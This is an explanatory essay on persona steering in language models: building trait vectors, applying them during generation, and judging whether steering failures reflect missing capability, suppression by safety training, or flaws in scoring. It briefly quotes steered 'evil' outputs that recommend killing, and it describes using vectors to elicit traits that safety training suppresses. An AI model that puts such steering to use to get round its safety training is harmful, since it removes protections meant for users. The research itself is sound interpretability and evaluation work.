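# Do failures of persona steering in language models reflect capability limits?

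## How a language model is steered toward a trait

Persona steering changes how a language model behaves while it generates text. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a trait, such as humour or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and adds that direction to the activations as the model writes. This changes the output completely for some traits and hardly at all for others. When steering has little effect, the model may lack the ability to express the trait, but the cause may also be the scoring, the direction itself, how strongly it was applied, or later training that suppresses the trait.

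The effect of steering can vary widely between traits, even under a single procedure. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten personality traits and had a second language model rate the steered answers from 0 to 100. Their "careless" vector raised the average rating from 2.8 to 96.2, while their "self-interested" vector, at the same nominal strength, raised it only from 7.7 to 20.8. A model trained on a huge body of human writing can very likely imitate a selfish person, and Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to safety training, though these results alone aren't enough to establish that. Their "dependable" vector did not raise the rating (93.5 before, 92.7 after) because the answers were already dependable.

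Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits in two models into "natural" (already there), "steerable" and "intractable". The "intractable" group includes both traits the model refuses to demonstrate and traits that never show up in a short answer. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens at each step of the steering procedure, because each step can fail on its own.

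### What the vector acts on

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the results to the existing numbers. Because layers don't overwrite the list, researchers can also add to it, and later layers will process the addition along with everything else.

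Steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations, so adding a fixed list of numbers to those activations can make the model funnier. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that represented words as lists of numbers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a result near "queen". Later work found comparable directions for honesty and harmlessness inside large language models. A direction that someone adds during generation to change behaviour is called a steering vector, and a steering vector for a character trait is called a persona vector. Such a direction is a useful summary, but it doesn't capture the whole mechanism by which a model produces jokes.

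A base model has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. An instruct model has been trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. This typically involves supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers and, more recently, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

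### Building the vector

Chen and colleagues developed the persona-vector framework for instruct models in 2025, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). Most later papers use this framework with small changes.

Steering starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, a strong language model writes the materials needed to build and test a steering vector. In Feng and colleagues' version, these are five pairs of contrasting system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. Half the questions are used to build the vector and half to test it. For humour, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, give the sample instruction "Always try to be humorous. Use jokes, puns, and playful language", and the contrasting prompt encourages seriousness.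 The questions can be answered with or without the trait. For example, both a decent and a malicious adviser could answer one that Zeng and colleagues list for "evil", about what to do on finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

Next, the model being steered answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine each of 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which makes 100 prompts per trait. Some answers are unusable. For example, a model told to be funny may write something flat or garbled. Another language model, the judge, therefore scores each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended behaviour and, separately, for whether it is coherent. Wu and Henriksson keep an answer only if it scores at least 50 on both, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues also use a threshold of 50. The pass rate is the share of answers to the trait-eliciting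 prompt that express the trait well enough to use.

If no answers pass this filter, there is no vector. Zeng and colleagues ran into this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which refused to write any positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". So a vector extracted from a model's own answers implies that the model could show the trait on request, at least some of the time and at least by the judge's scoring.

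For each answer that survives, the researcher records the residual stream at some layer for every token of the answer and averages over those tokens. One answer gives one list of numbers, h. Averaging h over all the trait-expressing answers, averaging it again over the opposite ones, and subtracting gives the persona vector:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The subtraction cancels what the two piles have in common, such as the topics of the questions and the use of English prose. It leaves the average difference between the piles, which with luck is mostly the trait.

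Papers differ on this step. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after the reasoning. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) departs further from the standard pipeline. It takes 200 pre-written pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, records the activation at the last token of each sentence, averages the differences between paired activations, and scales the result to length 1. This matters for whether steering failures reflect missing ability, because the model only has to read the trait with this method, whereas the standard pipeline requires the model to write it.

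### Adding it during generation

To steer, one picks a layer and adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream there, again and again, as the model produces each new token. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use this rule:

h becomes h + c · μ · v/|v|

Dividing v by its length |v| gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction. μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered, estimated by averaging over the last token of each extraction prompt. With a coefficient of c = 0.3, the added vector is therefore 30 percent as long as a typical activation.

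A toy model with two activation values per token illustrates how steering works. Suppose its average activations are (2, 2) and (4, 0) for two humorous answers, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) for two serious ones.

- The humorous mean is (3, 1) and the serious mean is (1, 1), so v = (2, 0).
- The length of v is 2, so v/|v| = (1, 0).
- With μ = 10 and c = 0.3, the rule adds 0.3 × 10 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).
- A token whose activation was (6, 8) now has (9, 8).

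Only the first number changed, because the two sets of answers had the same average for the second. A real residual stream has thousands of numbers, and adding v changes nearly all of them, but the arithmetic is the same. A negative coefficient steers the model toward seriousness instead.

Many papers skip the rescaling and write h + α · v, leaving v at the length the subtraction gave it. Wu and Henriksson do this with α = 2.0. The two coefficients are related by α = c · μ/|v|, so in the toy model α = 1.5 would produce the same step as c = 0.3. A coefficient copied from one paper may therefore have a quite different effect in another setup, and even within one paper a fixed α gives a bigger push to traits with longer vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues introduced their rescaling because they compared snapshots of one model from different points in pretraining, and typical activation lengths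 varied a lot between snapshots.

Feng and colleagues steer at the layer that worked best in their tests, while Wu and Henriksson use a single layer near the middle of each model for all traits.

### Scoring the result

The test uses new questions and drops the trait prompt, so any humour in the answers must come from the vector or the model's ordinary habits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 20 neutral prompts. The judge gives every answer a trait score, and the steering gain is the mean score with steering minus the mean without it. The "careless" vector of Feng and colleagues had a steering gain of 93.4 points, and the "self-interested" one 13.1.

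Papers do not all calculate gain the same way. Zeng and colleagues take the gain at their strongest coefficient and average it over all the layers they tried. If a vector raises the trait score by 40 points at one of five layers and does nothing at the other four, its gain is 8. Their cutoff for a steerable trait is 10, so they would classify this trait as intractable unless it was already strong without steering, while a researcher who had picked the right layer would have reported a clear success. Averaging suits their purpose, which is to map many traits coarsely, but interpreting a single failed result requires knowing how the gain was calculated.

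A trait score needs to be read alongside a separate coherence score, because steering hard enough along almost any direction makes the text incoherent, and incoherent text can still score high on a trait. In one example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a model steered toward evil had to continue a sentence about how a man would advise someone to influence others without their knowledge. The continuation recommended killing them, then drifted into a muddled story about a released prisoner who gets shot in the face. The judge gave it 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. The judge is also a language model and can misjudge either quality.

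### When the model follows no instructions

All of this assumes that the model follows its system prompt. A base model has not been trained to do so. Given an instruction to be funny and a question, it may well produce more instructions or questions, because those are plausible continuations of the text.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues get around this by turning the prompts into text for the model to continue. A third-person description of a character named Alex replaces the system prompt. The humorous version begins "Alex finds levity in everything", and the opposite version describes him as "constitutionally serious". The start of a situation, such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works", replaces the question, and the model continues from there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rewrote the original prompts in this form. Base models also aren't trained to mark the end of an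 answer, so the experimenters cut each continuation off at 64 tokens, which is enough for two or three sentences.

The remaining steps are the same as before: filtering the continuations, averaging, subtracting and adding. The test prompts leave out the description of Alex and give only the situation, so nothing in them makes him kind or cruel. One prompt reads "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". Without steering, an early snapshot of the base model OLMo-3-7B wrote that he would be producing things nobody else could produce. With the evil vector added, it wrote that Alex decided the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and that he did so. The judge scored the steered text 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

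Besides the character description, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried prompting for the evil trait with short dialogues in which Alex speaks next and with plain narration. Both of these formats included worked examples in the prompt. With the character description, 72 percent of the generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28 percent for narration and 14 percent for dialogue. The model was the same each time, so a low pass rate can reflect the prompt as much as the model.

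The change of format also means that trait scores from instruct and base models can measure somewhat different things, even though both use a scale from 0 to 100. On an instruct model, the judge rates a reply to a user, and a humorous reply is one that jokes. On a base model, the judge rates a fragment of prose about a man called Alex, who may be funny or may only be described as funny in a text that contains no joke.

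## What a capability limit would mean, and what else can make steering fail

Whether a steering vector's failure indicates a missing ability depends on how we define having the ability, and loose definitions give silly answers. Nearly every model is humorous if one good joke in a thousand answers is enough, but requiring a model to joke unprompted would exclude one that writes excellent comedy on request.

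### A definition that can be tested

Take every way of getting a trait out of a model that does not teach it the trait: system prompts, character descriptions, steering vectors at any layer and strength. For each such elicitation e, measure the mean trait score S(e) and the mean coherence score K(e) over many answers. Throw out the elicitations whose coherence falls below some floor k. The model's capability for the trait is the highest mean trait score that remains:

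C = max S(e), over all e with K(e) ≥ k

The model has a capability limit if C stays below a threshold fixed in advance. A trait score of 50 is a reasonable threshold, since researchers often require an answer to score at least that high before they use it to build a vector.

Other definitions of capability are similar. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance across questions and prompts to stay above a baseline and hold up under small changes in wording. It calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Averaging matters because a single good answer may be luck. For the same reason, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about reasoning tasks, uses two thresholds. It treats a task as practically impossible for the model if the probability of success is near zero, and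 as a stable capability only if the probability is above a second, higher threshold. A model that succeeds at one joke in fifty falls between the two, so calling it either able or unable to joke would be misleading.

Taking the maximum over elicitations tends to overstate the effect of steering. Suppose a researcher tries 30 combinations of layer and coefficient, none of which has any effect, and each mean score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 30 will look about 3 points better than it is. The best combination therefore needs to be measured again on new questions.

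The clause about teaching is the hardest part of the definition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts and sampling settings as background conditions. Changing the prompt therefore changes the conditions, while fine-tuning produces a different model. On their account, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This also separates suppression from inability, since a refusal is no evidence about what would happen if the model "tried".

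Steering falls between prompting and fine-tuning. It leaves the trained parameters unchanged, but adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as giving the layer one extra set of parameters. This is mostly not a concern with an ordinary persona vector, which comes from answers the model itself wrote. It is more of a concern with a vector optimised on thousands of outside examples, which may teach the model something new. Prompts can also teach. A prompt containing three finished jokes may show the model what to do or give it material to reuse, and testing on unrelated topics helps to tell which.

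### One success outweighs many failures

C is a maximum over a set, so every score a researcher observes is a lower bound on C (leaving measurement error aside). One elicitation that gets a coherent mean score above the threshold is therefore enough to refute the claim of a capability limit. A failure shows only that the elicitation tried did not work, because nobody can search the whole set.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the same argument about tests for dangerous capabilities. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that attackers can exploit. The model exploited 5 percent of them in the first evaluation. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them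 when allowed several attempts, so the original 5 percent was far below what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all, because no principled method can tell whether an elicitation was the best possible. That is right if an upper bound means a guarantee. But failures still carry some information, and how much they carry depends on the search. Let d be the probability that a search would find the trait if the model had it, and assume that the search never finds a trait that isn't there. A failed search then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the trait by

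1 / (1 − d)

Say a researcher initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the trait is missing. A failed attempt with one vector at one layer, with d = 0.3, raises this to 26 percent. A failed search with d = 0.95 raises it to 83 percent.

A researcher can estimate d by running the same procedure on traits that the model certainly has. If it works for nine out of ten of those, d is plausibly near 0.9 for traits of similar difficulty. Without such controls, the failure is almost impossible to interpret. Repeating the attempt doesn't help much either, unless the attempts can fail for different reasons. For example, trying twenty coefficients with one bad vector provides little more evidence than trying one.

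Individual answers deserve even less weight. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a capability failure, since the cause may be unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in parsing the answer. It relies instead on a stable pattern across many items of the same kind. For a persona, such a pattern would be, for example, that steering towards humour fails on both advice and factual questions, and under several phrasings of the trait description.

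### Manner and skill

Some traits are mainly styles of writing. A curt answer is short and a little cold, and a flattering one praises the user. Any model that writes fluent English was presumably trained on examples of both and can produce them. If steering fails to make such a model curt, the reason is probably not that the model is unable to write curtly.

Other traits are skills. To be funny, a model has to set up an expectation and break it in a way that a reader enjoys. Deceiving someone consistently requires keeping track of what they believe and every lie told so far. A model can lack these skills even when nothing suppresses them.

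Trait names don't sort neatly into the two groups, because one name often covers both. Writing an evil answer such as "Take the cash and return the empty wallet" takes very little competence, while manipulating a suspicious person over a long conversation takes a lot. Humour can likewise mean a playful manner, with exclamation marks and puns, or jokes that are funny. A steering experiment tests whichever of the two the judge's rubric scores. Harding and Sharadin discuss this as construct validity, which is whether a test resembles the ability it is meant to measure. A score for single short answers may be a valid test of curtness but a nearly worthless test of sustained deception.

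Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some evidence that the distinction matters. In the base model OLMo-3-7B, the four traits they tested became steerable at different points in pretraining and reached different maximum effects. Steering toward evil reached its full effect early, while steering toward humour had barely begun to work by the end. They attribute this to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, and say that the model was still acquiring the pragmatic competence that humour needs (roughly, a grasp of what people mean and expect beyond the literal words). This is plausible, but they did not measure pragmatic competence separately, and a weaker vector or a stricter judge for humour would produce the same ordering.

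### Rival explanations and the order in which to check them

At least seven different problems can leave a steered trait score roughly where it was:

| Explanation | What is going on | What one should observe |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive score | The answers change, but the judge doesn't register it | People reading the steered answers see the trait; the score also fails to separate answers written with the trait prompt from their opposites |
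| No headroom | The unsteered answers already show the trait | A high score before steering and a gain near zero; a negative coefficient lowers the score |
| Poor vector | The two sets of answers differ mainly in something else, such as length | Steering changes that other feature; a vector from different prompts works better |
| Wrong layer or strength | The direction is good, but the push is in the wrong place, too weak or too strong | The gain appears elsewhere in a sweep, or coherence collapses before the trait shows |
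| No single linear direction | The trait depends on several directions, or on context | Prompting produces the trait, but no single vector does at any layer |
| Suppression | Later training makes the model avoid the trait | Refusals or moralising; the base model, or a variant without the safety training, shows the trait |
| Missing ability | The model can't produce the trait | Prompts, examples and vectors all fail, including on the base model; the answers look like attempts that fall flat |

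In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the "dependable" vector looks like a case of no headroom, and the "self-interested" vector looks like a case of suppression. Negative coefficients lowered trait scores, as expected if the vectors worked and "dependable" only lacked headroom. The "self-interested" vector had little effect even at high coefficients, but a poor vector would also have little effect at any strength, so a further test is needed to distinguish suppression from a poor vector.

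It is plausible that no single direction will be enough. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found linear directions for the Big Five, the five broad personality dimensions most used in psychology, that worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. It can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the trait, whereas a steering vector has to change what the model writes. The same paper cites Bhandari and colleagues, who found that the Big Five steering directions are not geometrically independent, so pushing the model along one also moves it along others.

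It makes sense to run the checks in the order of the table, partly because the earlier ones take less work. Having people read fifty steered answers takes an afternoon, and the unsteered score is already in the results. A full sweep took Zeng and colleagues about 10 hours per trait on one high-end graphics processor for the smaller of their two models, and up to 13 for the larger. Showing that an ability is missing takes the most work, since it requires a varied search with controls.

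The other reason is that the later checks depend on the earlier ones. Researchers use the trait score to judge every sweep, new vector and comparison with a base model. If the score can't detect the trait, all of these results will be flat and look like a capability limit. No result is unique to missing ability. Missing ability would make steering fail everywhere, but so would a careless search, so this explanation gains support only as the others are ruled out. Several explanations can also hold at once. For example, a suppressed trait may have a poor vector because the model refused to write most of the examples.

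### The 53-trait audit

The audit by Zeng and colleagues is a good test of how far labels can go in separating these explanations. Their 53 traits come from four domains: clinicians talking to patients, general style and disposition, elementary-school teaching, and AI agents carrying out tasks. They steered two instruct models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, at five to seven layers and at coefficients up to 2.5. They then labelled each trait by its mean score without steering and its steering gain at the highest coefficient:

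- Natural: an unsteered score of at least 70 and a gain of at most 10.
- Steerable: an unsteered score below 70 and a gain of at least 10, with scores trending upward at one layer or more.
- Intractable: an unsteered score below 70 and a gain of at most 10, or no usable signal from the procedure.

The rules don't cover traits that start high and still gain more than 10 points. "Optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b is one such trait, with an unsteered score of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3. Zeng and colleagues treat it as steerable.

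| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because they leave out "evil", for which the standard procedure gave no vector.

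Most traits with small gains in the audit had high scores before steering. Without steering, the models already showed all nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness and collaborativeness, so small gains on those traits don't show that steering can't produce them. Zeng and colleagues tried a shortcut that relies mostly on the unsteered score. It calls a trait natural if that score is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. Its labels matched the full sweep's for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

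A trait labelled "natural" can still be one where steering failed, because the label has no lower limit on the gain. In gpt-oss-20b, "humorous" received the label with a gain of −27.4, which means steering toward humour made the answers much less humorous. A lack of headroom would produce a gain near zero, so something else went wrong, perhaps a poor vector or too strong a push. The high starting score is also weaker evidence of natural humour than it seems, because one of the elicitation questions listed for humour is "Tell me a joke."

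Only the intractable traits might seem to reveal capability limits. There are few of them, one in Qwen3-8B and five in gpt-oss-20b, and even these counts are slightly uncertain. They include one clinician trait per model, but Zeng and colleagues also write that "exploratory stance" and all ten clinician traits a psychologist had judged undesirable were steerable. Those eleven and the six natural traits account for all 17 clinician traits, which leaves none to be intractable.

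The label covers both refusals, which are suppression, and traits that don't show in a single answer, which may only reflect a limit of the test. A low gain alone is also enough for the label, and the cause could then be a poor vector or an effect confined to one layer. Real inability would get the same label, so the label can't distinguish it from these other causes. At least one case was not inability, because Zeng and colleagues got "evil" answers from gpt-oss-20b with a vector taken from a fine-tuned variant.

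The paper calls the labels a coarse partition, which is fair. Moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed no labels, but moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changed up to ten per model. Those changes hardly affect the overall results, but they could easily outnumber the members of a group of one or five.

Some of Zeng and colleagues' other caveats affect how to interpret a failure. They tested only two models, which differ in family, size and training, so a trait that one resists and the other doesn't has several possible causes. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models tested, so it graded its own answers. As a check, they had GPT-4.1-mini rescore steered answers from a third model. The curves looked similar, but the check covered only three traits. The labels also don't account for coherence.

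The missing controls are probably the most serious problem. Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors of the same length or with vectors built from shuffled labels, so they can't tell how much of a gain comes from the trait direction and how much from disturbing the model at all. This puts some of the successes in doubt too. "Hallucinating", for example, was among the most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, with a gain of 38.6, but a model disturbed in any direction might well start making things up. Sampling noise is a smaller worry. For the 22 traits with detailed records, each combination of layer and coefficient has about 200 scored answers, with a typical standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a standard error of roughly 1 point if the answers are independent.

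### What pretraining should already supply

Before any test, one's estimate of how likely a language model is to lack an ability depends on what one thinks it learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, because predicting human text requires modelling the people who write it and the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant.

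More formally, the persona selection model treats pretraining as producing a probability distribution over characters, and each later training example as evidence about which character the assistant is. In the notation of Bayes' rule, for a training example with input x and answer y:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

If a rude character is a third as likely as a polite one to give the answer in a training example, that example cuts the odds of rudeness to a third. Five such examples cut the odds to 1/243 of their original value. The rude character is now very improbable, but the model can still write him, and a suitable prompt or vector could elicit him. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

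If the view is right, base models should have directions for common human traits before any assistant training, and vectors taken from a base model should still work on the assistant built from it. Both predictions have some support. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction separating assistant-like characters from others in both instruct models and their base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished instruct model, but they tested only four traits. Marks and colleagues add that current methods may find representations carried over from pretraining more easily than others, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

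If the view is roughly right, a failure to steer a model toward a manner such as rudeness is a reason to suspect the method, since the training text is full of rude people. A base model has had no assistant training that could cause the failure, so the remaining possible causes are the way the trait is scored, the steering vector, the way the vector is applied and the unfamiliar prompt format.

Skills are different because a model's abilities limit how well it can play a character, as Marks and colleagues accept. Their examples include assistants that miscount the letters in "strawberry" because the underlying model can't count them correctly, even though the character would know the answer. Similarly, a base model could represent a witty man called Alex but be unable to write witty lines for him.

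A base model's limits also don't necessarily carry over to models trained from it. Under the persona selection model, later training can add new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling external tools, but how much it adds is unsettled. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

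## Checking whether the score can register the trait

Steering can change a model's answers substantially without changing the trait score. The answers may already have been near the top of the scale, or the judge may miss the change. In a small test, noise can also hide a real gain, and some questions give the model no opportunity to show the trait.

### Headroom

At a coefficient of 1, the "dependable" vector of Feng and colleagues raised the mean score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 93.5 to 93.7, and their "calm" vector raised it from 96.1 to 96.6. At a coefficient of −1, the scores fell to 68.9 and 54.8. Both vectors therefore work, but steering gain alone doesn't show this because the scores started near the top of the scale and could barely rise.

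A simple correction divides the gain by the headroom:

adjusted gain = (steered − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The result is the fraction of the available distance that steering covered. For five of the ten traits, at a coefficient of 1, it comes to:

| Trait | Baseline | Steered | Gain | Headroom | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 0.83 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 0.55 |
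| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 92.3 | 0.05 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 0.03 |

The correction is most useful for comparing "compassionate" with "self-interested". Their raw gains are almost equal, but the compassionate vector produced more than half of its possible gain, while the self-interested vector produced about a twentieth.

The adjusted gain is close to meaningless for "calm" and "dependable". "Calm" has 3.9 points of headroom, so one extra point in the steered score would raise its adjusted gain by 0.26. Its score falls to 95.5 at a coefficient of 2, and the adjusted gain goes from 0.13 to −0.15, although the answers are probably about as calm as before. An adjusted gain isn't worth computing when the headroom is no bigger than the noise in the mean score.

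The formula also assumes that the judge's scores can reach 100 in practice. Feng and colleagues tried the "dependable" vector at five layers, and its mean score was between 93.7 and 94.1 at each. If 94 is the practical maximum for that rubric, the headroom was 0.5 points, and the same gain of 0.2 gives an adjusted gain of 0.4.

Steering with a negative coefficient is the quickest check on a trait whose score starts near the top, but it only shows that the vector can lower the score. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered five instruct models up and down on each of the Big Five traits, scored from 1 to 5. In Qwen-14B, steering down on agreeableness took the score from 3.9 to 1.8, while steering up took it from 3.9 to 3.7. The 0.2 drop may be noise, but lack of headroom doesn't explain why the score failed to rise, because it had 1.1 points of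 room and rose by 0.3 to 0.9 in the other four models from similar starting points. A better check is to lower the starting score first, for example with a system prompt that asks for careless answers, and then steer toward "dependable".

The same problem exists at the bottom of the scale. Ministral-8B scored 1.0 on neuroticism without steering, the lowest possible score, and 1.0 again when Bhandari and colleagues steered it down. The headroom for steering away from a trait is the distance from the baseline to the bottom of the scale, which here is zero.

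### Comparing judges with each other and with people

Feng and colleagues had three models from different companies (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) score the same steered answers. Across ten traits and four coefficients, the three mean scores were never more than 3.4 points apart. For "self-interested" at a coefficient of 2, they were 20.8, 21.1 and 20.5, so the low score isn't specific to one judge. But all three judges used the same rubric and scored answers to the same questions, and a badly worded rubric would have skewed their scores equally.

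Three human experts and two model judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rated 200 answers on a five-point scale without knowing the coefficients. Each judge's correlation with the experts' mean rating averaged 0.91 over the ten traits and never fell below 0.87. The overall average rating was 3.28 for both judges and 3.29 for the experts.

This is good evidence that a strong judge can stand in for human raters, but the evidence is weaker for small effects. Each trait had only 20 answers, so a measured correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true one from about 0.78 to 0.96. Those answers also ranged from steered away from the trait to steered hard toward it, so a judge that could only tell strong expression from none would do well on them and still miss a gain of a few points.

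The experts also read answers to new questions, which Feng and colleagues adapted from a standard Big Five questionnaire, rather than the answers behind the 0 to 100 scores. The change of questions seems to have mattered. On the original test, averaged over the four coefficients, "careless" scored 46 and "self-interested" 11. On the new questions, the experts' averages were 2.22 for "careless" and 2.38 for "self-interested", so "self-interested", which had hardly responded to steering, scored slightly higher than "careless", which had responded most. Feng and colleagues read both low averages as confirming that these traits resist steering, which is odd for "careless". Averages over coefficients can't show how large the gains were on the new questions, but they do leave open whether "self-interested" would appear as resistant to steering with different questions.

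Moskvoretskii and colleagues got much less agreement when they changed the judge. They repeated their work on the evil trait in the base model OLMo-3-7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-4.1-mini, keeping the prompts, thresholds, layer and coefficient fixed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also filtered the answers that went into each vector, but the two versions of each vector were still very similar. The table gives their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) and the gains on test prompts in dialogue form.

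| Vector built from | Cosine similarity of the two versions | Gain, GPT-4.1-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character descriptions | 0.994 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
| Narration | 0.983 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Dialogue | 0.928 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

Vectors built from dialogue raise the score by about 19 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and about 46 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If a mean score of 50 counts as success, the result is a clear failure under GPT-4.1-mini (about 20) and a near miss under DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.8). The dialogue vector is also the weakest of the three under GPT-4.1-mini but the strongest under DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

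The judge's scoring probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The gains differ by 7 to 10 points when the two versions of a vector are almost identical, and the 27-point gap is between the two versions that differ most. On prompts in the other two formats, the gains measured by the two judges were within 4 points of each other for every vector. To isolate the effect of the scoring, both judges would have to rate the same answers, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

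The spread of the scores suggests one reason the judges disagree. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for the dialogue vector had a mean of 47.8 and a standard deviation of 48.8. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 50, so nearly every score must have been close to 0 or 100. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were much less spread out, which suggests that more of them fell in between. Two judges can agree on which of two answers is more evil and still produce very different averages if one of them rounds its scores to 0 or 100.

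Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against two human raters, who agreed with it on 91 percent of pairs of answers (somewhat less for humour). In every pair, the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. The check therefore covers only obvious cases and leaves out scores between 20 and 70, where most weakly steered answers fall.

Researchers with a failed steering result can test the judge more directly by having the model answer the test questions under the trait prompt and again under the opposite prompt, then scoring both sets with the same judge. If the scores differ by 60 points, the judge can register the trait, at least when it is strong. The answers must be unfiltered, because answers that this judge has already passed will look well separated even if the judge is poor. If the model refuses the trait prompt, people can write the examples.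 Adding some answers that express the trait mildly, ranked by people, shows whether the score also rises with small increases in the trait.

### How small a gain the test can detect

A gain that doesn't differ significantly from zero may still be real. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 prompts with ten answers each. Their evil vector from character descriptions had a mean gain of 11.2 points on prompts of the same kind, and the per-answer differences had a standard deviation of 26.5.

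A true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of reaching significance at the usual 5 percent level (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). If all 200 answers are independent, the standard error is 26.5/√200 = 1.87, and the smallest detectable gain is about 5 points. But the ten answers to each prompt tend to resemble each other. In the worst case, they carry no more information than one answer, so the effective sample size is 20. The standard error is then 26.5/√20 = 5.93, and the smallest detectable gain is about 17 points.

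Real tests fall between these extremes. With n prompts, m answers to each, a standard deviation s and a correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt, the smallest detectable gain is

2.8 · s · √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (n · m))

With ρ = 0.2, the smallest difference the test above can detect is about 9 points. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 only lowers this to about 8. Using the same 1,000 answers on 100 prompts lowers it to 4, so writing more prompts is usually better than sampling more answers.

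In the worst case, a true gain of 10 points would reach significance only about 40 percent of the time, so a null result needs a confidence interval. With a standard error of 5.93, a measured gain of 2 points has a 95 percent interval from about −10 to 14, which rules out a gain of 20 but not a gain of 10. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured a gain of 3.7 points for the dialogue vector on narrative prompts, with a p-value of 0.064. That result is not enough evidence to conclude that steering failed.

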